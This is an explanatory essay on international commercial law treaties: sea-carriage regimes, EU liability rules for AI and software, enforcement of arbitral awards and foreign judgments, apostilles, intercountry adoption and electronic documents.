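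The Hamburg Rules oblige new members to leave the Hague Rules, so that one regime would replace the other. Only some states moved, which left two regimes, as the ports' association IAPH notes in *United Nations Convention on the Carriage of Goods by Sea*. The Dutch record shows that Egypt and Lebanon left the Hague Rules in 1997, but it lists no exit for a dozen other Hamburg members, among them Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. On paper, those dozen states may owe different duties under two treaties. China and Australia mixed parts of the Hague-Visby and Hamburg texts in their own statutes.

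This confusion leads to litigation. CMI describes a cargo of machinery that shifted in the hold on its way from Antwerp to Yemen, causing losses of about $3.6 million. The carrier admitted liability up to the Hague-Visby limit, but the owners claimed $200,000 more under the Hague limit because a clause in the bill of lading mentioned the 1924 convention. In 2016 the English Court of Appeal ruled that the clause meant the Hague-Visby version. In another case, in 2022, an Australian judge had to choose among four regimes, identified six in the process, and allowed the carrier to limit its liability to £100.

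The Rotterdam Rules were supposed to give sea carriage a common rule. CMI supplied the first draft in 2001, and UNCITRAL's working group negotiated it until 2008. The rules cover electronic documents and journeys that continue by road or rail, and CMI says that shipowners, shippers and insurers all support them. But CMI is advocating for a text it helped to write, and its own list of documents includes a reply to criticism from the European Shippers' Council and two freight forwarders' associations in 2009. The Council objected especially to "volume contracts", which cover a series of shipments and let the parties depart from many of the rules. It feared that carriers would use them to push liability back onto smaller customers. The major shipowners' organisations welcomed the convention, even though it took away their oldest defence.

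Twenty-five states signed the Rotterdam Rules, representing more than a quarter of world trade by CMI's count. The convention needs twenty ratifications to enter into force, but only Spain, Togo, Congo, Cameroon and Benin have ratified, none of them since 2019, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Carriage of Goods*. Norway, Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands have passed the necessary laws and are waiting for their main trading partners to ratify. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Rotterdam Rules ratification status in the US* (2016) reported that many in the trade expected enough other states to follow if the United States ratified, but the United States has not done so.

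The dispute over who pays is therefore only part of the explanation. A state that adopts the Rotterdam Rules before its trading partners adds another regime to those its traders already face, and the benefit of uniformity comes only when those partners join. The Aircraft Protocol avoided this problem because an airline in the first state to join could offer its lenders better security, whatever other states did. A change in sea-carriage law, by contrast, mostly moves the cost of damaged cargo from one insurer to another.

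### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed to make it easier to sue over harm involving AI. The proposal left each country's law of fault in place and changed how claimants could prove their case. Suppose a hospital's software wrongly ranks a patient as low-risk, staff send the patient home, and the patient has a stroke. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the patient must prove that the developer was careless, that the carelessness affected the software's output, and that the output led to the injury. Most of the evidence for the first two points is in the developer's files.

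The disclosure duty addressed that problem by letting a court order the provider or user of a high-risk system, as defined in the EU AI Act, to hand over relevant evidence. The claim had to be plausible, and the claimant had to have made a reasonable attempt to get the evidence directly. If the defendant refused the order, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless the defendant proved otherwise.

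The presumption of causation covered the link between the fault and the output. If the patient showed that the developer had skipped a required test on older patients, that the omission had probably influenced the ranking, and that the ranking led to the injury, the court would presume that the omission caused the wrong ranking. The developer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the properly tested version gave the same result. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only where the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. The patient would still have had to prove fault and injury.

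Few were strongly attached to this compromise. In 2020 the European Parliament had asked for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for operators of high-risk AI. Consumer organisations thought the proposal too weak because victims would still have to show fault. Technology industry associations thought it duplicated the AI Act and the new product liability rules, and worried about having to disclose trade secrets. Several governments were reluctant to change their own rules of evidence. In January 2025 Kosma Złotowski, who was responsible for the file in the Parliament's internal-market committee, called the directive premature and unnecessary, but Axel Voss, who led the work in the legal affairs committee, wanted to keep it.

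The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and did so that October. Voss blamed industry lobbying. Lobbying played a part, and the Commission was promising business less regulation at the time, but the draft was also weak as harmonization. It set only a minimum, so countries could keep or adopt rules more favorable to claimants. It also relied on national definitions of fault without changing them, so a developer would have faced 27 negligence laws with a similar procedure under each.

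### Product liability for software

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on the same day, became law in 2024. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside commercial activity.

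The victim must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. The directive contains two devices that closely resemble those the Commission withdrew. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if it refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts will presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or, failing that, certain other firms in the supply chain.

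The hospital patient could therefore sue the software's manufacturer under the new directive. The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data, so it would not help a job applicant whom a recruitment program rejects because of ethnicity. It also does not help a patient harmed by a hospital's careless use of sound software. The withdrawn directive would have helped both the applicant and this patient, whose claims now depend on national law and, for the applicant, on existing rules against discrimination.

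Software companies had objected to the product directive too, but it required less change from governments. Manufacturers in every member state had been subject to strict liability for decades, so the dispute was about extending a familiar rule to a new product. With few exceptions, member states may not give victims more or less protection than the directive does, so developers face nearly the same law across the EU. The EU could also adopt the directive by majority vote, whereas a government whose software industry objected to a convention could stay out of it.

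No comparable global text exists. UNIDROIT included exploratory work on AI in its 2023 to 2025 programme but gave it low priority and had not begun it by November 2025. Its planned study of digital risks starts with medium priority, behind projects on crowdfunding, insolvent insurers and construction contracts.

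## Arbitral awards and court judgments that other countries accept

A state has to change its own rules about who wins a dispute to join the sales convention or one of the shipping treaties, but it can recognize foreign court judgments and arbitral awards without changing those rules. Arbitral awards are the rulings of private arbitrators whom the parties choose instead of a court. Governments have negotiated worldwide recognition treaties for both judgments and awards. The New York Convention on awards had 172 members in January 2026, according to the list *Contracting States*. The Hague Conference's 2019 convention on judgments had 33 members a few months later, and 27 of those were the EU and its member states.

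### Enforcing a foreign award

Suppose the contract for the pumps refers disputes to arbitrators in Singapore. The pumps fail, the arbitrators order the Indian seller to pay the Polish factory €400,000, and the seller, which keeps all its assets in India, refuses. The factory now needs an Indian court to seize those assets. India, Poland and Singapore all belong to the United Nations' *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*. A conference in New York adopted it in 1958, and it entered into force a year later, after three states had joined. Indonesia, South Africa and the United Kingdom also belong to it, although they, like India, have not joined the sales convention.

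The treaty also protects the agreement to arbitrate. If the seller had sued in India despite the arbitration clause, Article II would have required the Indian court to send the two firms to arbitration if the factory asked, unless the clause was void or impossible to carry out. The negotiators added this rule on their last day, according to the judges' guide from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA).

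To enforce its award, the factory gives the Indian court the award and the agreement to arbitrate, each as an authenticated original or a certified copy. It adds a certified translation of any document that is not in an official language of India. It does not have to prove again that the pumps were defective. *The exercise of judicial discretion*, a study of how courts handle these applications, describes this as a presumption that the award is entitled to enforcement.

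National law governs the rest of the procedure, including the deadline for applying and which court to apply to, but a state may not impose substantially heavier conditions or higher fees than it does for domestic awards. National rules can still obstruct enforcement. ICCA's guide argues that the losing firm's assets in a country should be enough for its courts to take the case, but American courts also require the firm to have a sufficient connection with the place where the court sits.

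States may limit the convention to awards made in other member states. ICCA puts the share that do so at about two-thirds, while Linklaters' *Table of parties to the Convention* (2023) counts 82 states, just under half. Because the convention has 172 members, the restriction excludes few awards whichever figure is right. India's courts are stricter and apply the convention only to awards from countries, such as Singapore, that the government has named in its official gazette.

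### What the loser can argue

Under Article V the Indian court can refuse enforcement only for one of seven reasons. The seller has to raise and prove any of the following five:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid, or one side lacked the legal capacity to make it.
- The seller had no proper notice of the proceedings or could not present its case.
- The arbitrators decided something that the two firms had not submitted to them.
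- The tribunal or its procedure departed from what the firms had agreed or, where they had agreed nothing, from the law of the place of arbitration.
- The award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where the arbitrators made it has set it aside or suspended it.

The court may also refuse enforcement on its own initiative if its law does not allow arbitration of this kind of dispute or if enforcement would be contrary to its public policy.

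None of the seven grounds for refusing to enforce an award covers a mistake about the facts or the law. If the arbitrators allowed a buyer five months to complain, and any Indian judge would have allowed five weeks, the seller still has to pay. Even if the seller proves one of the grounds, the court can still enforce the award, because the convention says only that it "may" refuse. Article VII also lets the winner rely on any national law that is more generous than the convention. In 1996 a court in Washington enforced an award against Egypt that an Egyptian court had set aside. A United Nations commentary calls the convention a "ceiling" on the control that national courts may exert, with states free to exert less.

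A refusal has effect only in the country that refuses. If an Indian court refused to enforce the factory's award, the factory could still try to collect from a bank account the seller held in Dubai. No international court supervises the convention, though ICCA's guide points out that a state whose courts misapply it is in breach of its treaty obligations. Tribunals under investment treaties have occasionally found states liable because their courts failed to honour a valid arbitration agreement.

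### Public policy

The public-policy exception is the least precise of the seven grounds, and a court that read it broadly could refuse almost any award it disliked. Most courts have read it narrowly. The best-known example is an American case from 1974. A United States company had stopped building a paperboard mill in Egypt when war broke out in 1967 and Egypt cut off diplomatic relations, and arbitrators ordered it to pay damages. The company argued that American policy towards Egypt had required it to leave. The court enforced the award anyway, and limited the exception to violations of the enforcing country's "most basic notions of morality and justice".

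India shows how easily courts' reading of the public policy exception can change. Its Supreme Court read the exception narrowly for foreign awards in 1994. In 2011 it applied a much wider test, taken from a domestic case, that let judges refuse an award for an obvious legal error. The losing party could then argue the merits again. The court reversed itself two years later, and in 2015 Parliament wrote the narrow reading into the arbitration act. Hungarian courts have read the exception broadly enough to cover very high legal fees.

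Parties that lose in arbitration often invoke public policy to resist enforcement of the award, but they seldom succeed. *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration* (Alford, Baltag et al., 2022) examines the 553 enforcement cases in Kluwer's arbitration database that courts in 74 jurisdictions decided between 2010 and mid-2020. Losing parties raised the public policy exception in 44 per cent of the cases, and courts accepted it in 19 per cent of those, or about one in twelve of all the cases.

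### How often courts refuse

Arbitration lawyers often say that courts enforce about 90 per cent of awards. In the Kluwer cases the figure was 73 per cent. That is probably lower than the overall rate, because publishers select decisions that lawyers will want to read, and databases have no reason to include the short orders judges sign when the loser does not object. The researchers acknowledge this bias.

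Drahozal, Childress and colleagues (2024), in *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?*, avoided the problem by using the dockets of the United States federal courts, which list every case filed. They found 960 petitions to confirm, enforce or set aside international awards between 2011 and 2019. The Kluwer database contained opinions for only 92 of them. The courts ruled against the award on one of the legal grounds in 3.3 per cent of cases, excluding those the parties settled or withdrew and a few partial results. The figure was 8 per cent with procedural failures included, such as a lack of authority over the losing party.

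These averages include awards made in the United States, which are an easier test of recognition. For awards from abroad, 5.7 per cent failed on the legal grounds and 14.3 per cent failed for any reason. When the loser contested recognition, more than a quarter of the foreign awards failed. Drahozal and colleagues warn against reading this as bias, since foreign winners may have weaker cases or face losers with no American connections. American courts probably rarely reject the content of a foreign award, but a winner who files in the wrong court can still fail to have the award recognized.

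Published evidence suggests that Chinese courts also have a good record of enforcing foreign awards. Wolters Kluwer's *Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards in China Between 2012-2022* covers 193 rulings, of which 91 per cent enforced the award in full, 2 per cent in part and 7 per cent not at all. Nearly half the cases took under 180 days, and about 8 per cent took more than two years. *An Empirical Study on Recognition and Enforcement* found 37 refusals or rejections in publicly available cases over the two decades to 2021, even counting awards from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Both studies depend on what Chinese courts and databases publish, so the true refusal rate may be higher or lower.

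All these studies leave out awards that losers paid without a court case and awards that winners never tried to enforce because they expected to fail. Drahozal and colleagues consider another common claim, that losers pay 90 per cent of awards voluntarily, to be unsupported.

### A model law for procedure

The New York Convention left the conduct of arbitration to national law. Each state decided how to appoint arbitrators when the parties could not agree, how far judges could interfere during the case, and when they could set an award aside. The rules on setting awards aside also affected other countries, because an award that a court has set aside at home may be unenforceable abroad. English law, for example, still allows an appeal to a judge on a point of law unless the parties have excluded it.

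UNCITRAL took up this problem more than twenty years after the convention. It adopted its Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration in June 1985, after six years' work, according to *The 1985 UNCITRAL Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration* (1987). UNCITRAL (1985) explains that it chose a model law to give states flexibility but urged them to change the text as little as possible. The drafters took the convention's grounds for refusing a foreign award and made them, with small changes, the only grounds on which a court may set an award aside in the country where the arbitrators made it. A state that had already accepted these grounds for foreign awards therefore found little new in the list.

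UNCITRAL counts 127 jurisdictions in 93 states with legislation based on or influenced by the model law, including Hong Kong, Scotland and several American states. England, France, Sweden, Switzerland and New York are not on the list, though they are among the most popular places to arbitrate. Of the 194 awards in the Chinese study whose place of arbitration was known, 86 were made in London. Recognition therefore did not depend on a common procedure, although the model law has probably made awards from less familiar places easier to trust.

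The Kluwer cases support the same conclusion. Courts upheld 77 per cent of the awards that losers asked them to set aside under national law, and enforced 73 per cent of foreign awards under the convention. If national laws still protected local firms, the first figure should be well below the second. The same selection bias affects both figures but is unlikely to have made them similar.

A model law is easier to amend than a convention, but states do not have to follow the amendment. In 2006 UNCITRAL amended its model law to relax the requirement that arbitration agreements be in writing and to let courts enforce interim orders that arbitrators make during a case, such as asset freezes. Twenty years later about 50 of the 127 jurisdictions use the 2006 text. The others still have the 1985 version or something like it, so the model law has produced two generations of statutes, much as the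 1968 protocol did for the Hague Rules.

The latest revision concerns awards that exist only as electronic files. The convention's requirement of an "original award" assumes paper. UNCITRAL's *Recognition and enforcement of electronic arbitral awards* (2025), the draft for the final round of talks, let arbitrators make an electronic award if neither side objected, and barred courts from refusing enforcement solely because an award was electronic. It left national law to determine how to prove that a file is authentic and unaltered. UNCITRAL (2026) reports that the commission adopted its revision on 6 July 2026.

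UNCITRAL adopted a recommendation on how courts should interpret the New York Convention for electronic awards, rather than trying to amend the treaty. It had done the same in 2006 for a clause that mentions "letters or telegrams". A recommendation does not bind judges, but an amendment would have needed 172 ratifications to keep the text uniform. Orangi's *UNCITRAL Working Group II Examines Enforcement Questions Surrounding Electronic Arbitral Awards* is a first-hand account of the February 2026 talks. Several delegations, most persistently Israel's, worried that any wording on digital authenticity would give courts a new excuse to refuse awards. Bahrain and France were more concerned that too much caution would make arbitration less efficient.

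### The judgments talks that failed

If the Polish factory had won its €400,000 in a Warsaw court instead, no worldwide treaty would have obliged India to enforce the judgment. The Hague Conference first tried to fill this gap with a convention in 1971, but it took effect between two members only if they also signed a supplementary agreement with each other. Connecting every pair of members would have required 45 agreements for ten members and 4,950 for a hundred. Only Albania, Cyprus, Kuwait, the Netherlands and Portugal ever joined, and no two of them signed a supplementary agreement.

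Western European governments had less need for the Hague text by then. In 1968 the six members of the European Economic Community had agreed on common rules about jurisdiction, a court's authority to hear a case, and on that basis promised to enforce each other's judgments almost automatically. This left outsiders worse off, because French law lets a French citizen sue almost anyone in France, and the other members now had to enforce the resulting judgment even against an American firm that had never done business in France.

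In 1992 the United States asked the Hague Conference to negotiate a worldwide convention. American state courts already enforced foreign judgments fairly readily, while American judgments often met resistance abroad, so a treaty on recognition alone would have helped the United States most and given European governments little. In return, European governments wanted limits on the reach of American courts, so the talks also covered jurisdiction.

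The American negotiator Arthur von Mehren proposed sorting the grounds of jurisdiction into three groups. Every member would recognise judgments based on approved grounds, and courts could not use prohibited grounds. Courts could still use any other ground, but other members would not have to recognise the resulting judgments. The delegates could not agree on what belonged in each group. Europeans wanted to ban the American practice of hearing any claim against a foreign company that did regular business in the state, even claims unrelated to that business. Americans could not accept the European rule that a victim may sue where the injury happens, because the United States Constitution requires the defendant to have had some deliberate contact with the place.

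A preliminary draft of 1999 followed the European model closely, and the United States rejected it as a basis for agreement. The internet made agreement harder, because a website is accessible everywhere and no one could say where its owner should expect to be sued. A diplomatic session in June 2001 ended with a text full of bracketed alternatives on intellectual property, consumer contracts and other subjects. In 2014 the United States Supreme Court decided that normally only the courts of a company's home state can hear every kind of claim against it, which removed most of what the Europeans had objected to.

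### Choice of court

The conference went back to the one ground of jurisdiction that nobody disputed, the agreement of the parties. The 2005 Convention on Choice of Court Agreements applies where two businesses have agreed that only one country's courts may hear their disputes. If the pump contract named Singapore's courts, the Singapore court would have to take the case, courts in other member states would have to turn it away, and all members would have to enforce the judgment, subject to a short list of exceptions. The convention does not cover consumer or employment contracts or claims for personal injury.

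The 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements was meant to do for courts what the New York Convention had done for arbitrators. It entered into force only in October 2015, when the EU joined Mexico, and later members include Singapore and Switzerland. The United States signed in 2009 but has not ratified. No one in the US strongly opposed its content, but federal officials and the body that drafts uniform state laws could not agree on whether to implement it through federal or state statutes.

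### The 2019 Judgments Convention

The conference then returned to judgments in general. HCCH's *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) leaves each state's courts free to hear whatever cases their own law allows, and determines only which of their judgments other members must enforce. A court asked to enforce a judgment may not review the merits.

The negotiators secured agreement by leaving out the most contentious subjects. Article 2 excludes seventeen, including family law, insolvency, carriage of goods and passengers, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The list also covers competition cases, except those about price-fixing and similar cartels where both the conduct and its effect were in the country that gave the judgment. Members can exclude further subjects by declaration if they have a strong interest in doing so, but other members then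 need not recognize their judgments on those subjects.

A judgment on any remaining subject qualifies if it meets one of thirteen conditions in Article 5, nearly all of which describe a link between the court and the case. Had India joined, the factory's Warsaw judgment would qualify there if the seller had a Polish branch that handled the sale, or had argued its case in Warsaw without disputing the court's authority. It would also qualify if the contract required delivery in Poland, unless the seller's activities clearly did not amount to a "purposeful and substantial connection" to the country. That exception reflects the American constitutional rule that had helped cause the earlier talks to fail.

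The condition for accidents is much narrower. If a pump exploded in the Polish factory because of a faulty casing the seller had made in India, an injured worker could win a negligence claim against the seller in Warsaw. But the judgment meets this condition only if the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the court, regardless of where the injury happened. The seller made the casing in India, so India would not have to enforce the judgment unless the seller had some other link with Poland. Article 15 would still let India enforce it under its own law.

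Under Article 7, a court can refuse to enforce even a qualifying judgment. The grounds include inadequate notice to the defendant, fraud, a conflicting judgment, and proceedings that ignored an agreement to use another country's courts. Article 7 also has a public-policy exception, which expressly covers unfair procedure and threats to the state's security or sovereignty. Article 10 lets a court refuse to enforce damages that go beyond the actual loss. If an American jury awarded $1 million in compensation and $5 million as punishment, a court abroad could enforce the $1 million and refuse the rest.

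Article 29 reverses the 1971 method by applying the convention between any two members by default. A state can decline relations with a particular newcomer within twelve months, and a newcomer can do the same to existing members when it joins. Ukraine is a member and Russia has signed, so if Russia ratified, Ukraine could refuse to enforce Russian judgments without leaving the convention. No member had used this right by May 2025, according to HCCH's official table of members, *Convention of 2 July 2019* (2025).

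The convention entered into force in September 2023. Its members are the EU, every EU state except Denmark, and Albania, Andorra, Montenegro, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. The United States signed in March 2022 but has not ratified, and neither have Costa Rica, Israel, Kosovo, North Macedonia or Russia.

| | New York Convention (1958) | Judgments Convention (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the decision-maker's authority | The parties' agreement | One of thirteen listed conditions |
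| Excluded subjects | Each state may exclude non-commercial disputes | Seventeen, plus any a state adds by declaration |
| Review of the merits | Not among the grounds for refusal | Expressly forbidden |
| Damages beyond actual loss | No special rule | Court may refuse that part |
| Relations with a particular member | No right to decline | Right to decline within a set time |
| Members in 2026 | 172 | 33 |

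### Why states accept awards more readily

The New York Convention is 61 years older than the 2019 convention, and its early growth was slow too. The United States joined only in 1970 and Britain in 1975. The 2019 convention also applies only to lawsuits that began after it took effect between the two countries, so few judgments can have benefited yet and firms have little experience to judge it by. Its newness is a reason not to call it a failure. But the 1971 convention is over fifty years old, and no court has ever had occasion to apply it.

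The size of American damages worried governments for decades. A bilateral judgments treaty that Britain and the United States drafted in 1976 collapsed largely because British insurers feared American jury awards. If damages were still the main obstacle, Article 10 of the 2019 convention and a similar clause in the 2005 convention should have removed it. Arbitrators can also award very large sums, and the New York Convention has no special rule on damages. Article 10 may even have made the 2019 convention less attractive to the United States, because it mostly affects American judgments.

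Consent is a better explanation. Two firms that sign an arbitration clause have accepted the arbitrators' authority in advance, so the treaty doesn't have to list acceptable links between the tribunal and the case. This avoids much of what the Hague delegates argued about in the 1990s. But consent cannot be the full explanation, because the 2005 convention also rests entirely on the parties' agreement, and it took ten years to enter into force.

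The 2005 convention differs from the New York Convention mainly in who decides the dispute. Arbitrators belong to no state, and each side usually has a say in choosing them. A government can therefore enforce their award without vouching for another country's judges, who may be corrupt, or under political pressure when the defendant is foreign. China's record suggests that this matters a great deal. Its courts handled dozens of London awards between 2012 and 2022, but first recognised an English court judgment only in 2022. English judges are no less reliable than London arbitrators, but China was bound by treaty to recognise the awards and not the judgments. It had accepted that obligation for private tribunals long before it would consider one for foreign courts.

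Recognition of judgments works well where governments trust each other's courts. EU states enforce each other's judgments with almost no formalities. They also share rules on jurisdiction and a Court of Justice that interprets them, which is roughly what Hague negotiators failed to agree on.

The success of arbitration has probably also weakened the case for a judgments treaty. A firm that worries about enforcement can put an arbitration clause in its contract, so it has little reason to lobby its government for one. Basedow's point about incentives applies here too, since refusing a judgment hurts the party that won it but neither of the courts. A judgments treaty would most help people who never had a contract with the defendant, such as the worker injured by the pump. They have no trade association to press for one, and the 2019 convention covers their claims only under its narrowest conditions.

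## Apostilles, adoption certificates and electronic trust services

Courts that enforce a foreign judgment accept another court's decision about who was right. Some of the foreign certificates that officials handle every day require much less confidence in the country that issued them. To accept an apostille, an official need only believe that a signature is genuine. To accept an adoption certificate, a state has to believe that another state properly investigated a child's history. Electronic trust services, which confirm things such as who signed a file, require confidence in a private company's whole system, sometimes before it has produced the signature in question.

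### What an apostille certifies

Suppose the Polish factory wants an Indian lawyer to collect its arbitral award and signs a power of attorney before a notary in Warsaw. An Indian court cannot tell whether the notary's signature is real. Under the old procedure, called legalisation, a Polish official who knew the notary's signature would certify it, a more senior official would certify that official's signature, and so on up to someone whose signature the Indian consulate had on file. The consul would certify that last signature, and India's foreign ministry might then have to certify the consul's.

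HCCH's *Convention Abolishing the Requirement of Legalisation for Foreign Public Documents* (1961) replaced this chain with one certificate, the apostille, issued by an authority in the country the document comes from. Loussouarn's *Explanatory Report on the Hague Convention of 5 October 1961* says the drafters wanted the simplest possible formality that would not make it harder to check a document's origin. The apostille is the most a member state may demand, and some states accept foreign documents without one.

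An apostille is a standard form with ten numbered items. It certifies that the signature on a document is authentic, in what capacity the person signed and, where there is a seal or stamp, whose it is, but it doesn't certify the content. If a registrar signs a birth certificate with the wrong date of birth, the apostille is still valid. The convention also covers a notary's certificate on a private document, so a seller of worthless diplomas could get a notary to certify the signature on one, and then get an apostille for the notary's certificate. A foreign employer might easily mistake the apostille for proof of the degree. HCCH's *Apostille Handbook* (2023) therefore repeats a recommendation that issuing authorities print a note about this limit on their apostilles.

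The Apostille Convention takes very little control away from the state that receives a document. That state's own law determines whether the document is admissible, what it proves, whether it is too old and whether it needs a translation. Its officials may even conclude that someone has altered the document. The convention also excludes administrative documents that deal directly with commercial or customs operations, such as import licences.

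### Checking a doubtful apostille

Each issuing authority must keep a register with the number and date of every apostille and the name and capacity of the person who signed the document. Anyone may ask the authority, without giving a reason, to confirm that an apostille matches its register entry. The convention does not list grounds for refusing an apostille. HCCH advises officials with doubts to contact the issuer first, and accepts refusal if, for example, the apostille is forged, has come off its document or comes from an office with no power to issue it. An unusual shape or an old date does not justify refusal. A state also may not require the issuer's confirmation before accepting an apostille, because that would bring back part of the legalization chain.

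For a long time people hardly used apostille registers. In a 2021 survey, 35 per cent of responding states said that people checked their register fewer than ten times a year or never. States that kept statistics on public online registers reported from hundreds to millions of checks a year. States with online registers may also issue more apostilles, but the difference is so large that convenience probably explains much of it. An official who has to write to a foreign ministry to check an apostille will usually accept it unchecked.

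By January 2026, 59 parties issued electronic apostilles or ran an online register, and 42 did both, according to HCCH's *1961 Apostille Convention* (2026). Under the treaty, a party must accept a valid electronic apostille, but it may reject the electronic document the apostille comes with if its own law requires paper. One government complained about such refusals at an online meeting in May 2025. When delegates met again that December, they could not tell whether the cause was domestic law, poor training or misunderstanding, or how many countries had the problem, so they supported a questionnaire to find out.

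### Objections to new members

Six states signed the Apostille Convention on the day it opened in October 1961, and it entered into force in 1965. By October 2021 it had 121 parties, more than two-thirds of which had joined in the previous thirty years. Algeria became the 128th party in November 2025, according to the Hague Conference's monthly updates on the website Conflict of Laws. Viet Nam followed in December, and a July 2026 article on the same site puts the total at 130. The Apostille Handbook estimates that authorities issue tens of millions of apostilles a year.

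An existing party to the Apostille Convention can object to a newcomer within six months. The convention then applies between the newcomer and the other parties, but the newcomer and the objecting state continue to use legalisation with each other. The 2019 Judgments Convention has a similar right to decline relations. A state that loses confidence in another party after the six months can only leave the Apostille Convention altogether, at the end of one of its five-year terms.

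The Treaty Database's *Convention abolishing the requirement of legalisation for foreign public documents*, the official record, lists objections to 26 states joining the convention. Germany objected to all of them except China and has withdrawn only seven of its 25 objections. It has maintained its objection to India since 2005, whereas Belgium, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain withdrew theirs within five years. Twelve states objected to Bangladesh joining in 2024 and 2025.

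Most states that object give no reason, but those that do have had several motives. Hungary objected to Azerbaijan in December 2004 because Azerbaijan had not named its issuing authorities, and withdrew the objection ten weeks later, once Azerbaijan had named them. The United States objected to Liberia in 1995 because it doubted that Liberian officials would honour American apostilles, and withdrew only in 2015. Most of the 27 states that objected to Kosovo did so because they did not recognise it as a state. Austria and Germany, which did recognise it, cited its documents' poor security, and Germany offered to reconsider if the system improved.

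An apostille covers only signatures, but a state that accepts apostilles still has reason to care about the offices behind them. If a corrupt registrar signs false birth certificates, every apostille on them will be correct and the receiving state will still get false documents. A consulate that legalises documents one at a time can look into the suspicious ones, and a state that accepts apostilles loses that opportunity.

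### Adoption certificates

The Hague Conference's 1993 convention on intercountry adoption deals with facts that nobody can confirm by checking a signature against a specimen. Its drafters wanted to prevent the abduction and sale of children, and to ensure that an adoption valid in one country was valid in the others. They assigned each enquiry to whichever of the two countries involved was better placed to make it.

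Authorities in the child's country of origin must establish that the child is legally free for adoption and, after considering placement with a family in that country, that adoption abroad is in the child's best interests. They must also make sure that the parents or guardians consented freely and without payment, and that the mother, where her consent is needed, gave it after the birth. Authorities in the receiving country must establish that the applicants are eligible and suitable and have had any counselling they need, and that the child may enter the country and live there permanently.

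Every member state designates a central authority to run the system. People who want to adopt apply to the authority in their own country, which sends a report on them to the central authority in the child's country. That authority prepares a report on the child and proposes a match. Neither country repeats the other's enquiries, but under Article 17 both must agree before the child's country entrusts the child to the applicants.

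Central authorities can delegate much of this work to accredited bodies, usually adoption agencies. An accredited body must be non-profit, have qualified staff and accept supervision by the state that accredited it. It may work in another member state only if both states authorise it. The convention prohibits improper financial gain but allows reasonable professional fees, so an agency may still depend on a steady number of adoptions to pay its staff.

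After an adoption, the state where it took place certifies that the adoption followed the convention and records who gave the two agreements and when. Article 23 requires every other member state to recognise the adoption automatically. A state may refuse only if the adoption is manifestly contrary to its public policy, taking the child's best interests into account. This exception is of little use against fraud. If officials discover two years later that someone forged the mother's consent, refusing recognition could leave the child without legal parents in the only home it remembers. The receiving state's best protection is therefore its power to withhold agreement before the adoption.

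HCCH notes that the adoption convention, unlike several other Hague conventions, does not exempt documents from legalisation, so an adoption file may contain multiple apostilles. Apostilles help officials confirm that a birth certificate came from the registry, but not that the woman named on it is the child's mother.

### Guatemala

Before 2008, private notaries handled most adoptions in Guatemala. One lawyer could act for both the birth mother and the foreign couple, and no judge had to approve the result. Foreign couples paid tens of thousands of dollars, which gave intermediaries a strong incentive to find children. Guatemala joined the adoption convention in 2002 but left this system in place. Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom objected to the accession, using a six-month procedure like the one in the Apostille Convention. In 2003, Guatemala's Constitutional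 Court ruled the accession invalid on grounds of treaty procedure.

The United States had not yet joined the convention, and Americans were still adopting from Guatemala, more than 4,000 children in 2007. The American embassy did its own checks. It required a DNA test to show that the woman giving up the child was the mother, and in August 2007 it added a second test to show that the child applying for a visa was the one tested earlier. The tests could expose a false mother but could not show whether a real one had been paid or threatened.

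Guatemala passed a new adoption law in December 2007 that ended the notaries' role and created a central authority. The convention took effect for the United States in April 2008. The American government let pending adoptions from Guatemala continue but refused to approve new ones because it did not consider the reformed system ready. In 2010 a commission against impunity, set up with United Nations help, reported irregularities in more than 60 per cent of the pending cases, including forged documents and stolen children. The same year the United States withdrew from a plan to restart adoptions on a small scale.

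The five objecting states were right to doubt Guatemala's checks, but their objections protected those states more than the children, because the largest receiving country kept accepting adoptions from Guatemala. Reform came when that country was about to stop. This suggests that refusing recognition puts pressure on an issuing state only if the states that matter most to it refuse together. The timing doesn't prove this, because Guatemalan critics had campaigned for a new law for years. Conflict of Laws reports that Guatemala became the 93rd member of the Hague Conference itself in March 2026.

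Some receiving states have since abandoned the system altogether. In 2021 a Dutch government committee reported serious abuses in adoptions from 1967 to 1998, nearly all from before the convention could apply. It also judged that the current arrangements were still open to fraud. In 2024 the Netherlands decided to phase out intercountry adoption.

### Electronic files in place of paper

Many laws require a document in writing, a signature or an original, and legislators wrote them with paper in mind. If a statute says a guarantee must be in writing, a court might refuse to enforce one that the parties made by e-mail. UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce deals with this problem through functional equivalence. Its drafters identified what each paper requirement was for and set out what an electronic file must do to serve the same purpose.

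Writing lets people reread the terms, so an electronic file counts as writing if its information stays accessible for later reference. A signature identifies the signer and shows approval, so an electronic method that does both can replace it if it is reliable enough for the purpose. People rely on an original to know that nobody has changed the text, so a file counts as an original if there is reliable evidence that it is complete and unaltered. The Hague Conference has adopted the same idea for its certificates and now says on its website that electronic and paper apostilles are functionally equivalent.

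The other principle is technology neutrality, under which the law does not require or favour a particular technique. A typed name, a password or an encrypted signature can each be valid if it serves its purpose. Neutrality keeps a statute from going out of date, but people cannot know in advance whether a court will find their method reliable.

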